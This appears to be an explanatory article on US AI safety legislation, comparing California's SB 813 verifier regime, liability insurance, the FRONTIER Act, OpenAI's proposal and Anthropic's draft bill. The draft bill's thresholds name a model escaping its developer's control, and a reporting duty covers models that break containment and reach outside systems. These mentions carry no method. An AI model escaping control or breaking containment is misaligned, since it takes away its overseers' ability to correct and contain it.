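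California adopted a version of the idea in September 2026, when the governor signed SB 813. (LawAI's essay says the bill failed, but *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, confirms that it became law.) CIO Dive reports that the law sets out how verifiers can assess AI systems for compliance with state law. A companion law creates a register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. A California Assembly analysis of SB 813, written before the final vote, described verifiers who could assess whether a model goes "above and beyond" the minimum requirements. Assessing that would take much more interpretation than checking compliance.

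LawAI proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that the people assessing the risk would lose their own money if they were too lenient. An insurer also has to turn a vague judgement into a price. If it thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of paying out $1 billion, it needs to charge at least $1 million a year. The largest catastrophes, though, could cause more damage than any insurer could pay for, so its price would reflect only part of the risk.

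Independent investigations are also expensive. Semafor reports that METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, used about $400,000 worth of AI services to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that OpenAI paid for them. METR's findings may be fair, but a regulator that needed the same arrangement for every incident would depend on the companies it was investigating.

### Anthropic's draft bill

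Several federal proposals would give outsiders more power over how a developer interprets its safety criteria. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Analyzing an earlier federal draft, LawAI explains that verifiers would regularly evaluate whether a company's efforts to reduce risk were adequate. They would therefore judge the safeguards themselves as well as whether the company had kept its promises.

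OpenAI published its own federal proposal in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the proposal gives much more detail on overriding state laws than on threshold definitions, measurement methods or the institutions that would do the assessing. Under OpenAI's plan, the evaluator can't block a release.

Anthropic's plan would let the government block one. On 16 October, Politico reported that the company had been showing lawmakers a draft bill. Anthropic confirmed this to Reuters (published by CNA as *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*) and Bloomberg (published by The Business Times as *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*). Its spokesperson said the bill represents the proposals in the company's *Advanced AI Framework* from June.

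Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Quartz (2026) reports that the June framework also covered a fourth danger, the use of AI to speed up AI development.

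The first interpreters would be evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of this kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, answered critics of the threshold in the company's draft bill by saying that it came directly from California law. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The numbers are the same, but California uses them to decide which risks a developer must write about, so a high threshold there means less paperwork. In the draft, they determine when the government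 may stop a model, and a high threshold means that some dangerous models stay in use.

The word "imminent" makes the threshold harder to meet, and it is also vague. If experts think a model has a 1% chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people within a year, the expected number of deaths is 100, twice the threshold. But a judge could reasonably decide that a 1% chance over a year isn't imminent.

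Mowshowitz argues that the threshold is too high because the Hugging Face attack, which caused neither 50 deaths nor $1 billion in damage, "would not trigger anything". This is slightly overstated, because the threshold for blocking concerns what a model might do, and a minor incident could still be evidence of a much larger risk. Cimino also says the draft requires developers to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems.

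Other critics quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* object that the government would find it hard to win in court. According to Nathan Calvin of Encode, the department would have to show in detail that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would not defer to its view. The judge would also have to consider the harm a ban would do to the developer. In the nuclear cases, by contrast, the court deferred to the regulator's technical judgement and told it to ignore costs when deciding what was adequate.

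Charlie Bullock of LawAI calls the bill "pretty reasonable", though he thinks it is weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He criticises it for not requiring the government to license auditors, because unlicensed auditors might compete to offer developers the least troublesome audit. Cimino says Anthropic is still considering how to prevent such "evaluator shopping".

Bullock also warns that a president who disliked a particular company could abuse the government's emergency powers, which is a reason to limit them. The government used this kind of power in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Mowshowitz, who wants the government to be able to block models quickly, calls that intervention "ad hoc" and would prefer a formal procedure that companies could promptly challenge in court.

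A judge who ruled on a request under the draft would normally have to explain how imminent the risk was and why, and later judges could use that explanation. But if the threshold is so high that the department rarely makes a request, there will be few rulings, and developers and their evaluators will do most of the interpreting. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described the bill in early November as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals in Congress.
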